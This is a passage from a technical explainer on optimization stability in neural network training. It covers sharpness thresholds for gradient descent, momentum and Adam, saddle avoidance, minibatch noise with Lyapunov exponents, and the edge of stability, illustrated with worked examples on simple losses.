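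With η = 0.5, the stability threshold is 4. The point (1, 1) has sharpness 2, so its multiplier across the curve is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The point (2, 0.5) has sharpness 4.25 and multiplier −1.125. Two runs that start near these points, with the same loss of 0.0002, show the difference in the error uv − 1:

| Step | Start at (1, 1.02) | Start at (2, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | −0.0003 | −0.0225 |
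| 2 | 0.0000 | 0.0251 |
| 3 | 0.0000 | −0.0282 |
| 4 | 0.0000 | 0.0315 |

Both points are perfect solutions with equal loss. The second repels the weights only because the learning rate is too large for it. At η = 0.4, its multiplier would be −0.7, and the error would shrink.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, use the same loss to show how the learning rate limits which minima gradient descent converges to. It can be expected to converge only to minima with u² + v² ≤ 2/η. When both weights are positive, this restricts u to between 0.22 and 4.47 if η = 0.1, and to between 0.52 and 1.93 if η = 0.5. The flattest minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have sharpness 2, so no minimum meets this condition when η > 1. For linear networks of any depth trained with squared error, they prove that such a critical learning rate always exists.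 Above it, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a minimum have zero volume in weight space.

*Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* extends this idea to deep networks. The learning rate determines which optima the algorithm can reach, and a run may converge to an orbit instead of a fixed point. The paper also uses stability to explain why linear maps with large singular values are hard to learn and why training error can get worse with depth. Small changes to the uv loss reproduce both effects. If the target is 3 instead of 1, the minima lie on uv = 3, where u² + v² is at least 6, so none of them attracts the weights at η = 0.5. If the target is 1 but the network multiplies k weights in a row, the sharpness at a minimum is the sum of 1/w² over those weights, which is at least k. With five weights, no minimum is stable at η = 0.5, even though the network can represent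 the answer exactly.

### When the minima form a connected set

The run from (1, 1.02) converged to about (0.990, 1.010), a different point on the curve from (1, 1). The multiplier along the curve is exactly 1, so the displacement in that direction did not shrink. The point (1, 1) is *Lyapunov stable*, meaning that runs starting close enough to it stay close, but it isn't *asymptotically stable*, which would also require them to converge to it.

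The same is true of any network with more weights than the qN training outputs it has to fit. The Hessian at an exact fit then has at least D − qN zero eigenvalues, so at least that many multipliers are exactly 1. No exact fit, however flat, can therefore pass the test that every multiplier must be below 1. Asking for the probability of reaching one particular minimum also makes little sense, since a run could end at infinitely many others right beside it.

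Chemnitz and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion. They call an isolated fixed point *Milnor stable* if gradient descent converges to it from a set of starting points with positive volume. It is *locally* Milnor stable if every neighborhood of the point contains a positive volume of starting points from which gradient descent converges to it without leaving that neighborhood. Neither definition requires all nearby starting points to converge. For example, with the loss x³ and η = 1/3, the update is x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)². From 0.5, the weight moves to 0.25, 0.188 and 0.152, and slowly approaches 0. From −0.5, it moves to −0.75 and −1.31, and diverges to minus infinity. The point x = 0 attracts nearby weights on its right and repels those on its left, so it is Milnor stable but not Lyapunov stable.

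In a connected set of minima, a minimum θ* is stable if, for every patch of the set around θ*, however small, gradient descent converges to some point in the patch from a positive volume of starting points. If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution that spreads over all of weight space, this is equivalent to the run having a positive probability of ending within any given distance of θ*, however small.

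The linear test then covers only the directions perpendicular to the set, and the multipliers of 1 along the set no longer matter. The minimum is locally stable in this sense exactly when the multipliers in all the perpendicular directions lie strictly between −1 and 1. Since the curvatures in those directions are all positive at such a minimum, the condition is again that the sharpness is below 2/η. For the uv loss at η = 0.5, the stable minima are the arc with u between 0.52 and 1.93 and its mirror image, where both weights are negative.

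Chemnitz and colleagues point out that the condition limits the learning rate when there is a single minimum, but when there is a whole surface of minima, it limits which of them a run can reach. A higher learning rate leaves only flatter ones. They suggest this may be why gradient descent finds networks that do well on new data. That explanation also requires flat minima to generalize better, for which they cite only heuristic support and some experiments.

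### Why runs almost never converge to saddles

The saddle of the uv loss at the origin has curvatures 1 and −1. At η = 0.5, the multipliers there are 0.5 along the line v = −u and 1.5 along the line v = u. A run that starts at (1, −1) stays on the line v = −u and converges to the saddle. A run that starts even slightly off that line has a component in the growing direction and eventually moves away from the saddle. Random initial weights have zero probability of falling exactly on the line v = −u.

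*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this. The paper calls a stationary point a *strict saddle* if at least one of its curvatures is negative, a definition that also includes most maxima. Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable, the curvature never exceeds K in absolute value, and the learning rate is below 1/K. If the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

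The proof starts with trajectories that stay near the saddle forever. By the *stable manifold theorem*, they all lie on a surface with fewer than D dimensions, which has zero volume. A starting point farther away can lead to the saddle only if the map sends it onto this surface after some finite number of steps.

The small learning rate ensures that these sets have zero volume too. If two different points θ and θ′ had the same image, then θ − θ′ would equal η(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)). But the length of that vector is at most ηK‖θ − θ′‖, which is less than ‖θ − θ′‖, so the map must be one-to-one. Since it also has a smooth inverse, it can't map a region with positive volume onto a surface. The union of countably many sets of zero volume also has zero volume.

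The assumption about K excludes even the uv loss, whose curvature grows without bound as the weights do. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that form connected sets, and required the curvature bound only inside a region that the weights never leave. The learning rate still had to be below 1/K. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covered other algorithms, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time. For SGD, *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proved that runs avoid strict saddles with probability 1.

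Larger steps are harder to handle because the map may then collapse whole regions. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, construct an example with two weights, x and y. The loss is x² + y²/4 for y above 30 and −x² + y²/4 for y below 10, with a smooth transition in between. The origin is a strict saddle. At η = 0.5, one step from any point with y above 30 sets x to exactly zero, because the curvature of 2 in that direction makes the multiplier zero. Then x stays at zero while y shrinks by a quarter at every step, so every run that starts in this region converges to the saddle. At η = 0.49, x would keep 2% of its value after the first step, and this remainder would grow again near the origin.

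Schaeffer and McCalla allow learning rates up to 2/K, provided that the points where some curvature equals exactly 1/η have zero volume and include no saddle. This condition rules out such collapses. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) shows that the condition is rarely a problem. It proves that, for any twice continuously differentiable loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles at almost every positive learning rate, without requiring a bound on the curvature.

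At any given weights, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in η of degree at most D. It equals 1 at η = 0, so it can be zero for at most D values of η. Taken over all weights and learning rates together, this implies that for almost every η, the weights where the determinant is zero have zero volume, so the map cannot collapse a region to zero volume. The proof also uses a version of the stable manifold theorem that holds even if a multiplier at the saddle is zero. Exceptional learning rates such as the 0.5 above exist, but changing them by a tiny amount removes the problem.

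Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) and has a kink at zero, so their loss is not twice differentiable everywhere. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, prove that at almost every learning rate the map still does not collapse a region of positive volume to zero volume. Their proof covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, and it allows minibatches and learning-rate schedules. They expect extending it to residual networks to be routine, while recurrent networks would need new methods. For networks with more weights than examples, concluding that runs avoid all saddles also requires showing that the saddles themselves take up no volume, and the proofs they cite for this cover only smooth activations.

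The same reasoning applies to minima that are too sharp. Musat and Boumal's general theorem covers any fixed point with a multiplier larger than 1 in absolute value, and a minimum with sharpness above 2/η has a multiplier below −1. So at η = 0.5, gradient descent on the uv loss converges to (2, 0.5), or to any other minimum outside the stable arcs, only from a set of starting points with zero volume. A run that starts far from the curve can still land on a sharp minimum, but the probability of this is zero.

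### Thresholds for momentum and Adam

With momentum, eliminating the velocity from the update equations leaves a rule for the displacement x along an eigenvector with curvature λ:

x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)x(t) − βx(t−1)

If x is multiplied by the same number μ at every step, then μ must satisfy

μ² − (1 + β − ηλ)μ + β = 0

This equation has two solutions, whose product is β. They are complex if ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)², and both then have absolute value √β. In that case, the displacement oscillates and shrinks by an average factor of √β per step. The earlier momentum run, with λ = 10, η = 0.25 and β = 0.9, is in this range, and its oscillations shrink by about 5% per step in the long run.

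Complex multipliers can't cause instability here, because their modulus, √β, is always below 1. As λ increases, the two multipliers become real and negative, and one reaches −1. Setting μ = −1 in the equation gives ηλ = 2(1 + β), the momentum threshold given earlier. With β = 0.9, the threshold on λ is 3.8/η, nearly twice that for plain gradient descent.

Adam's form of momentum averages past gradients, so each new gradient enters with weight 1 − β₁ instead of 1. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold for this form as 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), which is 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. On the loss x²/2, which has curvature 1, gradient descent with this momentum therefore converges at learning rates below 38. When the gradient is steady, averaging leaves the step length the same as in plain gradient descent, so in this sense momentum lets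 the optimizer stay stable at 19 times the curvature.

Adam also divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is the running average of the squared gradient. Stability therefore depends on the *preconditioned Hessian*, in which each row of H is divided by the corresponding √v + ε. For example, if √v is 0.01 for every weight, all curvatures become 100 times larger.

The linear calculation does not strictly apply to Adam, because v changes with the square of the gradient. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compare Adam with a "frozen" version that keeps v at its current value. Frozen Adam is linear on a quadratic loss and becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian passes 38/η. In their full-batch experiments, real Adam became unstable at the same point, even with β₂ as low as 0.9, where v changes quickly.

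| Update rule | Curvature that counts | Threshold | At β or β₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Hessian | 2/η | Not applicable |
| Momentum that adds gradients | Hessian | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Momentum that averages gradients | Hessian | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η |
| Adam with v frozen | Preconditioned Hessian | 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 38/η |

At a fixed point of Adam, both averages are zero, so only ε is left to divide by. With the default values η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the preconditioned curvature is 10⁸ times the ordinary one, and the threshold is 38,000. Any minimum with a curvature above 0.00038 in some direction is unstable under full-batch Adam at a constant learning rate. As the weights approach such a minimum, the gradients shrink, then √v shrinks, and the preconditioned curvature rises until the steps become too long. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes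 in Adam* (2025) links sudden jumps in the training loss to this kind of instability and tracks the curvature along the gradient to predict them. Lowering η raises the threshold, which is one reason Adam runs settle when the learning rate falls.

### Far from the fixed point

The multipliers at a fixed point describe what happens to small displacements, but not how small they must be. For the uv loss at η = 0.5, this can be worked out exactly on the line u = v, where one step changes both weights from c to 1.5c − 0.5c³. From c = 1.2 the run converges to (1, 1). From c = 2 it reaches (−1, −1), the flattest minimum on the other branch, in one step. Beyond c = √5, about 2.24, every step takes the weights farther from the origin, and they diverge. The multipliers at (1, 1) are 0 and 1 wherever the run starts, and they don't determine this threshold.

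Linear analysis also doesn't determine how long a run will spend near a saddle. Close to the origin of the uv loss, the component along u = v grows by a factor of 1 + η per step. Growing a thousandfold takes about 17 steps at η = 0.5, but about 690 at η = 0.01. If the negative curvature were −0.01 instead of −1, it would take about 69,000 steps at η = 0.01, and for most of that time the loss would look as if training had finished. The total delay also depends on how close the run comes to the saddle, which depends on where it started. Musat and Boumal cite work by Du and colleagues (2017) in which gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to escape from any starting point in a set of positive volume. Adding suitable random noise to the steps reduces this to a polynomial number.

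Training does not always diverge when a curvature exceeds the stability threshold of 2/η. In a small transformer that Farid trained with gradient descent, several curvatures stayed 5% to 14% above this threshold without the run diverging.

A stable minimum can also fail to attract the weights even when the loss has no other stationary point. Logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, has a convex loss. If no choice of weights classifies every example correctly, the loss typically has exactly one minimum, at finite weights. Gradient descent converges to this minimum from nearby whenever η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature at the minimum. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, investigated whether it also converges from every other starting point when η is below this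 threshold.

Classical theory guarantees this only if η is below 2/K, where K is the largest curvature anywhere, and the gap between the two limits can be wide. In one of their examples, 99 copies of one data point and one copy of its opposite all have the same label. If the points have length 1, then K is 0.25 and λ is 0.0099, so the guarantee holds only below η = 8, but the minimum remains stable up to about η = 202.

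For problems with one weight, Meng and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges from any starting point if the learning rate η is at most 1/λ. For every η above 1/λ, up to and including 2/λ, they construct a data set on which some runs converge to a cycle instead. With two or more weights, they can construct such a data set for every η up to 2/λ.

One of their one-weight data sets has 250 examples with x = 1, 200 with x = −1 and 15 outliers with x = 70, all with the same label. The minimum is at w = 0.22, and they set η to 1.5/λ, or about 6.3, so the multiplier there is −0.5 and the minimum is comfortably stable. A run that starts at w = 13 converges to it. A run that starts at w = 14.5 settles into a cycle of seven states:

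14.5 → 11.8 → 9.1 → 6.4 → 3.7 → 1.2 → −0.09 → 14.5

When w is well above zero, the model classifies the outliers correctly with high confidence, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The ordinary examples move w down by up to 2.7 per step. The last of these steps overshoots the minimum and makes w slightly negative, so all 15 outliers are misclassified. Their gradient is large because x is large, and it moves w back up to 14.5. The run from 13 instead passes through 2.2 and 0.13 without going negative, and is then close enough to the minimum for the linear analysis to apply.

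The run that Meng and colleagues used to illustrate the cycle converges to the minimum when the 15 outliers are removed. They suspect that such cycles need a few very large examples. On two real data sets with features scaled between −1 and 1, they ran gradient descent from 1,024 random starting points at each learning rate and saw no clear cycle at rates below 2/λ. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) follows up by studying data in which every example has the same length.

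## How minibatch noise changes stability

The multiplier 1 − ηλ describes one linear map applied repeatedly, but under minibatch SGD the curvature changes from batch to batch, and so does the map. The same fixed point can attract the weights under one batch and repel them under the next, and whether a run converges depends on the combined effect over many steps.

### A product of random matrices

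Suppose θ* is a point where every example's gradient is zero, such as an exact fit. If H(t) is the Hessian at θ* for the batch at step t, a small displacement δ changes according to

δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH(t))δ(t)

After t steps, the displacement is the starting one times a product of t random matrices:

δ(t) ≈ (I − ηH(t−1)) ⋯ (I − ηH(1))(I − ηH(0))δ(0)

With full batches, all the factors are the same matrix, and its eigenvalues determine whether a displacement grows or shrinks. Different batches usually have different eigenvectors, so one batch can turn a displacement toward a direction that the next batch stretches. The eigenvalues of the separate factors are then not enough to determine stability.

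With a single weight, the factors are ordinary numbers and their order doesn't matter. Take η = 1 and let each step draw one of two equally likely curvatures, 2.4 or 0.6. Each step then multiplies the displacement x by m = −1.4 or m = 0.4. "Stable" can mean three different things here:

- *Stability of the mean*: the average of x over all possible runs shrinks to zero. This requires the average multiplier to be between −1 and 1. Here it is −0.5, which is also the full-batch multiplier, so full-batch gradient descent converges.
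- *Stability of the mean square*: the average of x² shrinks to zero. This requires the average of m² to be below 1. Here it is (1.96 + 0.16)/2 = 1.06, so the mean square grows by 6% per step.
- *Stability of the typical run*: x shrinks to zero in almost every individual run. This requires the average of log |m| to be negative. Here it is −0.29, so a typical run shrinks by about 25% per step.

The logarithm appears because log |x(t)| equals log |x(0)| plus the sum of the log |m| drawn so far. By the law of large numbers, that sum divided by t approaches the mean of log |m|, which is the *Lyapunov exponent* of the process.

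After 100 steps, a typical run is at about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of its starting distance, while the mean squared distance is 340 times its starting value. A run ends up farther away than it started only if it draws the steep curvature at least 74 times out of 100, which happens in fewer than one run in a million. The runs that contribute most to the mean square draw it about 92 times. They have a probability of around 10⁻¹⁹ and end up about 10¹⁰ times farther away than they started. No realistic simulation would include one, and in a real network such a run would leave the region where the linear approximation holds long before reaching that distance.

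Changing the learning rate separates the three notions further. The last column is the factor by which a typical run's distance changes per step, averaged geometrically:

| η | Average multiplier | Factor for the mean square | Factor for a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | 3.39 | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | −2.30 | 9.21 | 1.17 |

At η = 1.5, full-batch descent diverges but typical SGD runs converge, because the flat batch has a multiplier of 0.1, which shrinks the distance to the minimum by a larger factor than the steep batch increases it. Mean-square stability always implies the other two kinds of stability, but neither of those implies the other.

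These figures assume each draw is independent. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and use each example once per pass. If the two curvatures belonged to a data set of two examples, every pass at η = 1 would multiply x by exactly −0.56, and the rare runs that dominate the mean square could not occur.

### A maximum that attracts SGD

If the two curvatures are instead 0.9 and −1.1, with η still equal to 1, their average is −0.1, so the average loss has a maximum at x = 0. Full-batch descent has a multiplier of 1.1 and moves away from it. The SGD multipliers are 0.1 and 2.1, and the average of their logarithms is −0.78, so in a typical run x shrinks by more than half per step and converges to the maximum. After 20 steps, the average of x has grown almost sevenfold, but only about 0.6% of runs are farther from the maximum than when they began.

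Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* that this happens whenever the average of log |m| is negative. Their simplest case has η = 1 and one curvature equal to 1, so half of all steps send the weight to zero, where it stays. The probability that the weight is still nonzero after t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, even though the average over runs grows exponentially.

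The result requires that the maximum be a fixed point under every batch, so that the gradient noise vanishes there, and that the learning rate be constant and fairly large. In the example, typical runs converge to the maximum only if η is between about 0.20 and 1.53. Below that range the noise is too weak to outweigh the average slope, and above it the steps are so long that runs diverge.

These conditions explain why the result does not contradict the 2020 proof that SGD avoids strict saddles with probability 1, which assumes that the learning rate shrinks to zero and that noise persists at the saddle. Ziyin and colleagues call their constructions a worst-case analysis. In another of these constructions, SGD leaves a point arbitrarily slowly at every learning rate up to 1. The example above comes close to this. Its fastest typical escape at any η up to 1 is about 0.5% per step, at η = 0.10.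 At that rate, the distance takes about 1,400 steps to grow a thousandfold, compared with 73 steps for full-batch descent at η = 1.

### Saddles without gradient noise

Neural networks have points where the minibatch noise vanishes but the average loss can still fall. In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Ziyin, Li and colleagues call these points *Type-II saddles* and attribute them mainly to symmetries, such as being able to swap two hidden units without changing the network's output.

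For a network with two weights in a row, the loss on an example with input x and target y is (uvx − y)²/2. At u = v = 0, both slopes are zero for every example. Near that point, the loss has curvature −xy along the line u = v and xy along the line u = −v. If the input is always 1 and the target is 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability, the curvatures along u = v are −1.1 and 0.9, as in the example above. Along u = −v, the multipliers at η = 1 are −0.1 and 1.9, so typical displacements shrink in that direction too. A typical SGD run that starts close enough to zero therefore misses the weak pattern in this very noisy data and converges to a network that always outputs zero. The best output would be 0.1, but this would lower the average loss only from 0.505 to 0.500.

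For small learning rates, Ziyin and colleagues reduce the condition to a signal-to-noise ratio. If h is the curvature of a random batch in the escape direction and its average is negative, the saddle attracts typical runs when the learning rate η exceeds about −2E[h]/E[h²], where E denotes the average over batches. In the example, this formula gives a threshold of 0.198, close to the exact value of 0.202. Larger batches reduce the noise, which makes convergence to the saddle harder.

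In one experiment, they compared the typical-run criterion with the mean-square one by fitting a network with a single hidden unit to 100 noisy examples. Its loss has a minimum with sharpness 7.7, a flatter minimum with sharpness 3.0, and a saddle where both weights are zero. Mean-square analysis predicts that a run at the sharper minimum will move to the flatter one when the learning rate rises. Runs from either minimum went to the saddle instead, and diverged only at still higher learning rates, as the typical-run criterion predicted.

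They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set while randomly replacing some labels at each step. With enough noise, many weights in the convolutional layers ended up near zero, in a pattern similar to the theory's prediction. When the noise was strong, the runs that did best on new images were close to the boundary of the region where weights collapse toward zero. These experiments make the effect plausible in real networks with very noisy labels or a high learning rate early in training. This evidence is weaker than the proof for one weight, because the theory is exact only for simple models and the experimenters added the label noise themselves.

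### Sharpness, batch size and non-uniformity

Minibatch noise affects which exact fits SGD can reach. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) demonstrates this with a loss averaged over two examples, which has two minima of equal curvature. Both examples have curvature 2 at x = 0, while at x = 1 one has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8. At η = 0.7, full-batch gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by −0.4 at each step, so it stays at whichever minimum it starts near. SGD started close to x = 1 always left and converged to x = 0. Near x = 1, each SGD step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example, so the displacement grows both in mean square and in a typical run, although its mean shrinks.

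For many weights, they describe a minimum by two numbers. One is the sharpness a of the average loss. The other is the *non-uniformity* s, which measures how much the curvature differs between examples. If Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i and H is the average Hessian, let

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ² − H²

This is the matrix version of a variance, and s is the square root of its largest eigenvalue. For SGD with batch size b, the mean square stays bounded if the largest eigenvalue of

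(I − ηH)² + η²(N − b)/(b(N − 1)) · Σ

is at most 1. With one weight, the condition is exact. In the example with curvatures 2.4 and 0.6, a = 1.5 and s = 0.9, so the expression at batch size 1 is 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, as before. If each step instead averaged two examples from a large data set with the same mix of curvatures, it would be about 0.66.

Requiring each of the two terms to be at most 1 separately gives a simpler test. When b is much smaller than N, it is

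a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √b/η

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum to satisfy the full condition. The one-weight example at η = 1 passes both parts, yet its mean square still grows. Raising the learning rate tightens both of the test's limits, while shrinking the batch tightens only the limit on non-uniformity.

Wu and colleagues tested these stability limits on a network with 898,510 weights and 1,000 pictures of clothing. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 reached a solution with sharpness 19.7, just below the limit of 20, and non-uniformity 45.2. The non-uniformity limit is 10 for SGD with batch size 1 and 20 with batch size 4, and SGD left the solution in both cases, as predicted. With some randomly labeled pictures added, the non-uniformity was 51.7. SGD with batch size 100, whose limit is about 100, stayed at the solution.

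Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness in their experiments, which the stability condition alone doesn't explain. In the networks they trained, sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional, so limiting one also limited the other. Linear stability does not address why the two are so closely related.

### The exact criterion for a single run

The condition of Wu, Ma and E concerns the mean square, so it can reject minima that most runs would converge to. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, use the typical run instead. They define the Lyapunov exponent of an exact fit θ* as

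Λ(θ*) = lim (1/t) E[log ‖(I − ηH(t−1)) ⋯ (I − ηH(0))‖]

as t goes to infinity, where the norm is the largest factor by which the product stretches a displacement perpendicular to the surface of exact fits. For one weight, this is the average of log |m|.

They prove that the sign of Λ determines which minima SGD can reach from random initial weights. If Λ is negative, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a minimum within any given distance of θ*, just as full-batch descent does when the sharpness is below 2/η. If Λ is positive, θ* has a neighborhood in which SGD has zero probability of converging to any minimum. The proof requires θ* to be *regular*, as nearly all minima should be. This condition excludes special cases, such as minima where an example's multiplier is exactly 0 or −1.

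With squared error and one example per batch, the Hessian of example i at an exact fit is gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that example. If every ‖gᵢ‖² is below 2/η, no single step can lengthen a small displacement, and the minimum is stable. If some examples exceed this value, stability depends on how often steps on the other examples shrink the displacements that these stretch, and therefore on the angles between the gradients. Chemnitz and Engel show that Λ can be computed from the N × N table of inner products between the gᵢ, so the matrices in the product can have one row per example instead of one per weight.

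The theorem covers networks with a single output, trained with batch size 1. Extending it to larger batches requires a new version of the regularity condition. Classification with cross-entropy is harder because it has no exact fit at finite weights. Chemnitz and Engel leave measuring Λ during training to others, and Lyapunov exponents are difficult to compute for large random matrices.

### Batch sharpness

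Most of a training run takes place far from any minimum, where these theorems do not apply directly. With full batches, the sharpness often rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, the regime known as the edge of stability. Under SGD it levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower the plateau. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different measure of curvature that does reach 2/η. They call it *batch sharpness*:

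batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the same random batch. A step of −ηg changes that batch's loss by about −η‖g‖² + η²gᵀH_B g/2. The average change over batches is zero when the batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, an SGD step raises, on average, the loss of the batch used to compute it.

In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, trained with squared error and mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose and then leveled off near 2/η at every batch size and learning rate η tested. The ordinary sharpness settled at a lower level. This regime has been named the *edge of stochastic stability*.

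A plateau at 2/η does not by itself show that instability limits training, because some averages of gradients and curvature also equal 2/η, at any learning rate, when SGD merely jitters around the minimum of a quadratic loss. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the threshold again. The same changes made earlier caused no spike. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch let the curvature rise again. The batch-size changes are the strongest evidence, because switching to smaller batches does not change the full-batch loss or its sharpness, which was already below 2/η.

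Their theorem shows that if the sharpness is at most 2/η and batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a margin proportional to η, the mean square of the batch gradient grows exponentially in the quadratic approximation. In the example with curvatures 2.4 and 0.6, the batch sharpness is 2.29, above the threshold of 2 at η = 1, and the mean square grows. But typical runs still converge, so a theorem about averages doesn't by itself explain why a particular run should become unstable at this threshold. The evidence that individual runs do so comes from experiments on image classifiers.

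### Why the full-batch sharpness stays lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, propose a formula for the gap between the sharpness and 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and suppose the sharpness is 2/η + y. Each step then multiplies x by −(1 + ηy) and adds random noise with variance η²σ², which gives

E[x(t+1)²] = (1 + ηy)²E[x(t)²] + η²σ²

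The noise keeps adding to the oscillation, so the mean square can remain constant only if the multiplier is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which requires y to be negative. Meanwhile, training tends to raise the sharpness at a rate p, and the oscillation lowers it at a rate kE[x²]/2, where k depends on the shape of the loss. The two balance when E[x²] = 2p/k. Substituting this and dropping the small η²y² term gives

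sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηkσ²/(4p)

Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so σ² is larger and the sharpness is lower. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees quantitatively with measurements on several CIFAR-10 networks.

An earlier experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They compared SGD at batch size 16 with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. The sharpness plateaued well below 2/η only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the Hessian at each step as well as the gradient. Gaussian noise, which moves the weights but leaves the linear map the same, did not lower the sharpness. Suitable Gaussian noise should have lowered it if only the variance of the gradient noise mattered. The formula may therefore describe the size of the gap in the runs that Liao and colleagues measured without fully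 identifying its cause.

### Momentum with small batches

With full batches, momentum raises the stability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that momentum has the opposite effect with small batches, where batch sharpness leveled off near 2(1 − β)/η. At β = 0.9, the small-batch level is 0.2/η and the large-batch level is 3.8/η, 19 times as high.

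A formula they derive for one weight shows how both can be true. If the batch curvature has average a and variance σ², the largest learning rate at which the mean square is stable satisfies

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

Momentum shrinks the first term, which comes from the average curvature, and enlarges the second, which comes from differences between batches. In the example with curvatures 2.4 and 0.6, momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit on η from 1.33 to 2.53 but lowers the limit for batch size 1 from 0.98 to 0.32. The full-batch oscillation at the threshold changes sign at every step, so successive gradients partly cancel in the velocity. Random fluctuations don't cancel this way, and each gradient keeps moving the weights over later steps, by a total of η/(1 − β) times its size.

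In one experiment, a fully connected network trained with batch size 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, which give a small-batch level of 50. Raising β to 0.95 at step 75,000 lowered that level to 25 and caused a spike in the loss. With full batches, the same change would have raised the threshold slightly. In another comparison, at batch size 4, momentum of 0.9 with η = 0.001 led to about the same sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01. The two settings have the same η/(1 − β), but the runs followed different paths through weight space.

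On the 8,000-image data set, "small" meant batches of up to about 16. The transition between the two extremes is broad, and neither formula gives the right level within it. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this range. Andreyev and colleagues tested networks only up to the size of ResNet18 and have no theorem that directly links batch sharpness to instability under momentum. They also define batch sharpness slightly differently, averaging the ratio gᵀH_B g/‖g‖² over batches instead of dividing one average by the other. For the curvatures 2.4 and 0.6, this gives 1.5 instead of 2.29, so values from the two papers are not always comparable.

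## Why training continues at the edge of stability

Linear stability analysis predicts that gradient descent fails wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because oscillation along the sharpest direction then grows at every step. In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed that when networks are trained with full batches and a fixed learning rate, the sharpness usually rises to 2/η and then hovers around that value. The loss goes up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over long ones. They named the rise *progressive sharpening* and the hovering the *edge of stability*. They found both in many architectures, data sets and loss functions, though optimization theory at the time explained neither.

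### One run in detail

Cohen, Damian and colleagues closely tracked a single training run of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that treats a picture as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error. The learning rate was 0.01, so the stability threshold was 200. For about 2,900 steps the sharpness climbed toward 200, and gradient flow predicted the weights well.

Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to jump from side to side along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The jumps grew, as a quadratic approximation predicts, until they raised the loss. The sharpness then quickly dropped below 200, the jumps shrank, and the loss began to fall again, whereas the quadratic approximation predicts divergence. The sharpness rose again and the cycle repeated. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated in two directions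 at once.

No quadratic approximation can explain the sudden drop in sharpness, because a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

In *Self-Stabilization* (2023), Damian, Nichani and Lee found the missing ingredient by expanding the loss to third order. Let θ̄ be the center of the oscillation, u the unit eigenvector for the sharpness S, and x the current displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced weights is

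∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xS(θ̄)u + ½x²∇S(θ̄) + terms of order x³

∇L(θ̄) is the slope at the center. Subtracting xSu moves the weights along u back toward the center, and they overshoot it. xSu has opposite signs on the two sides of the valley, so it nearly cancels over two steps.

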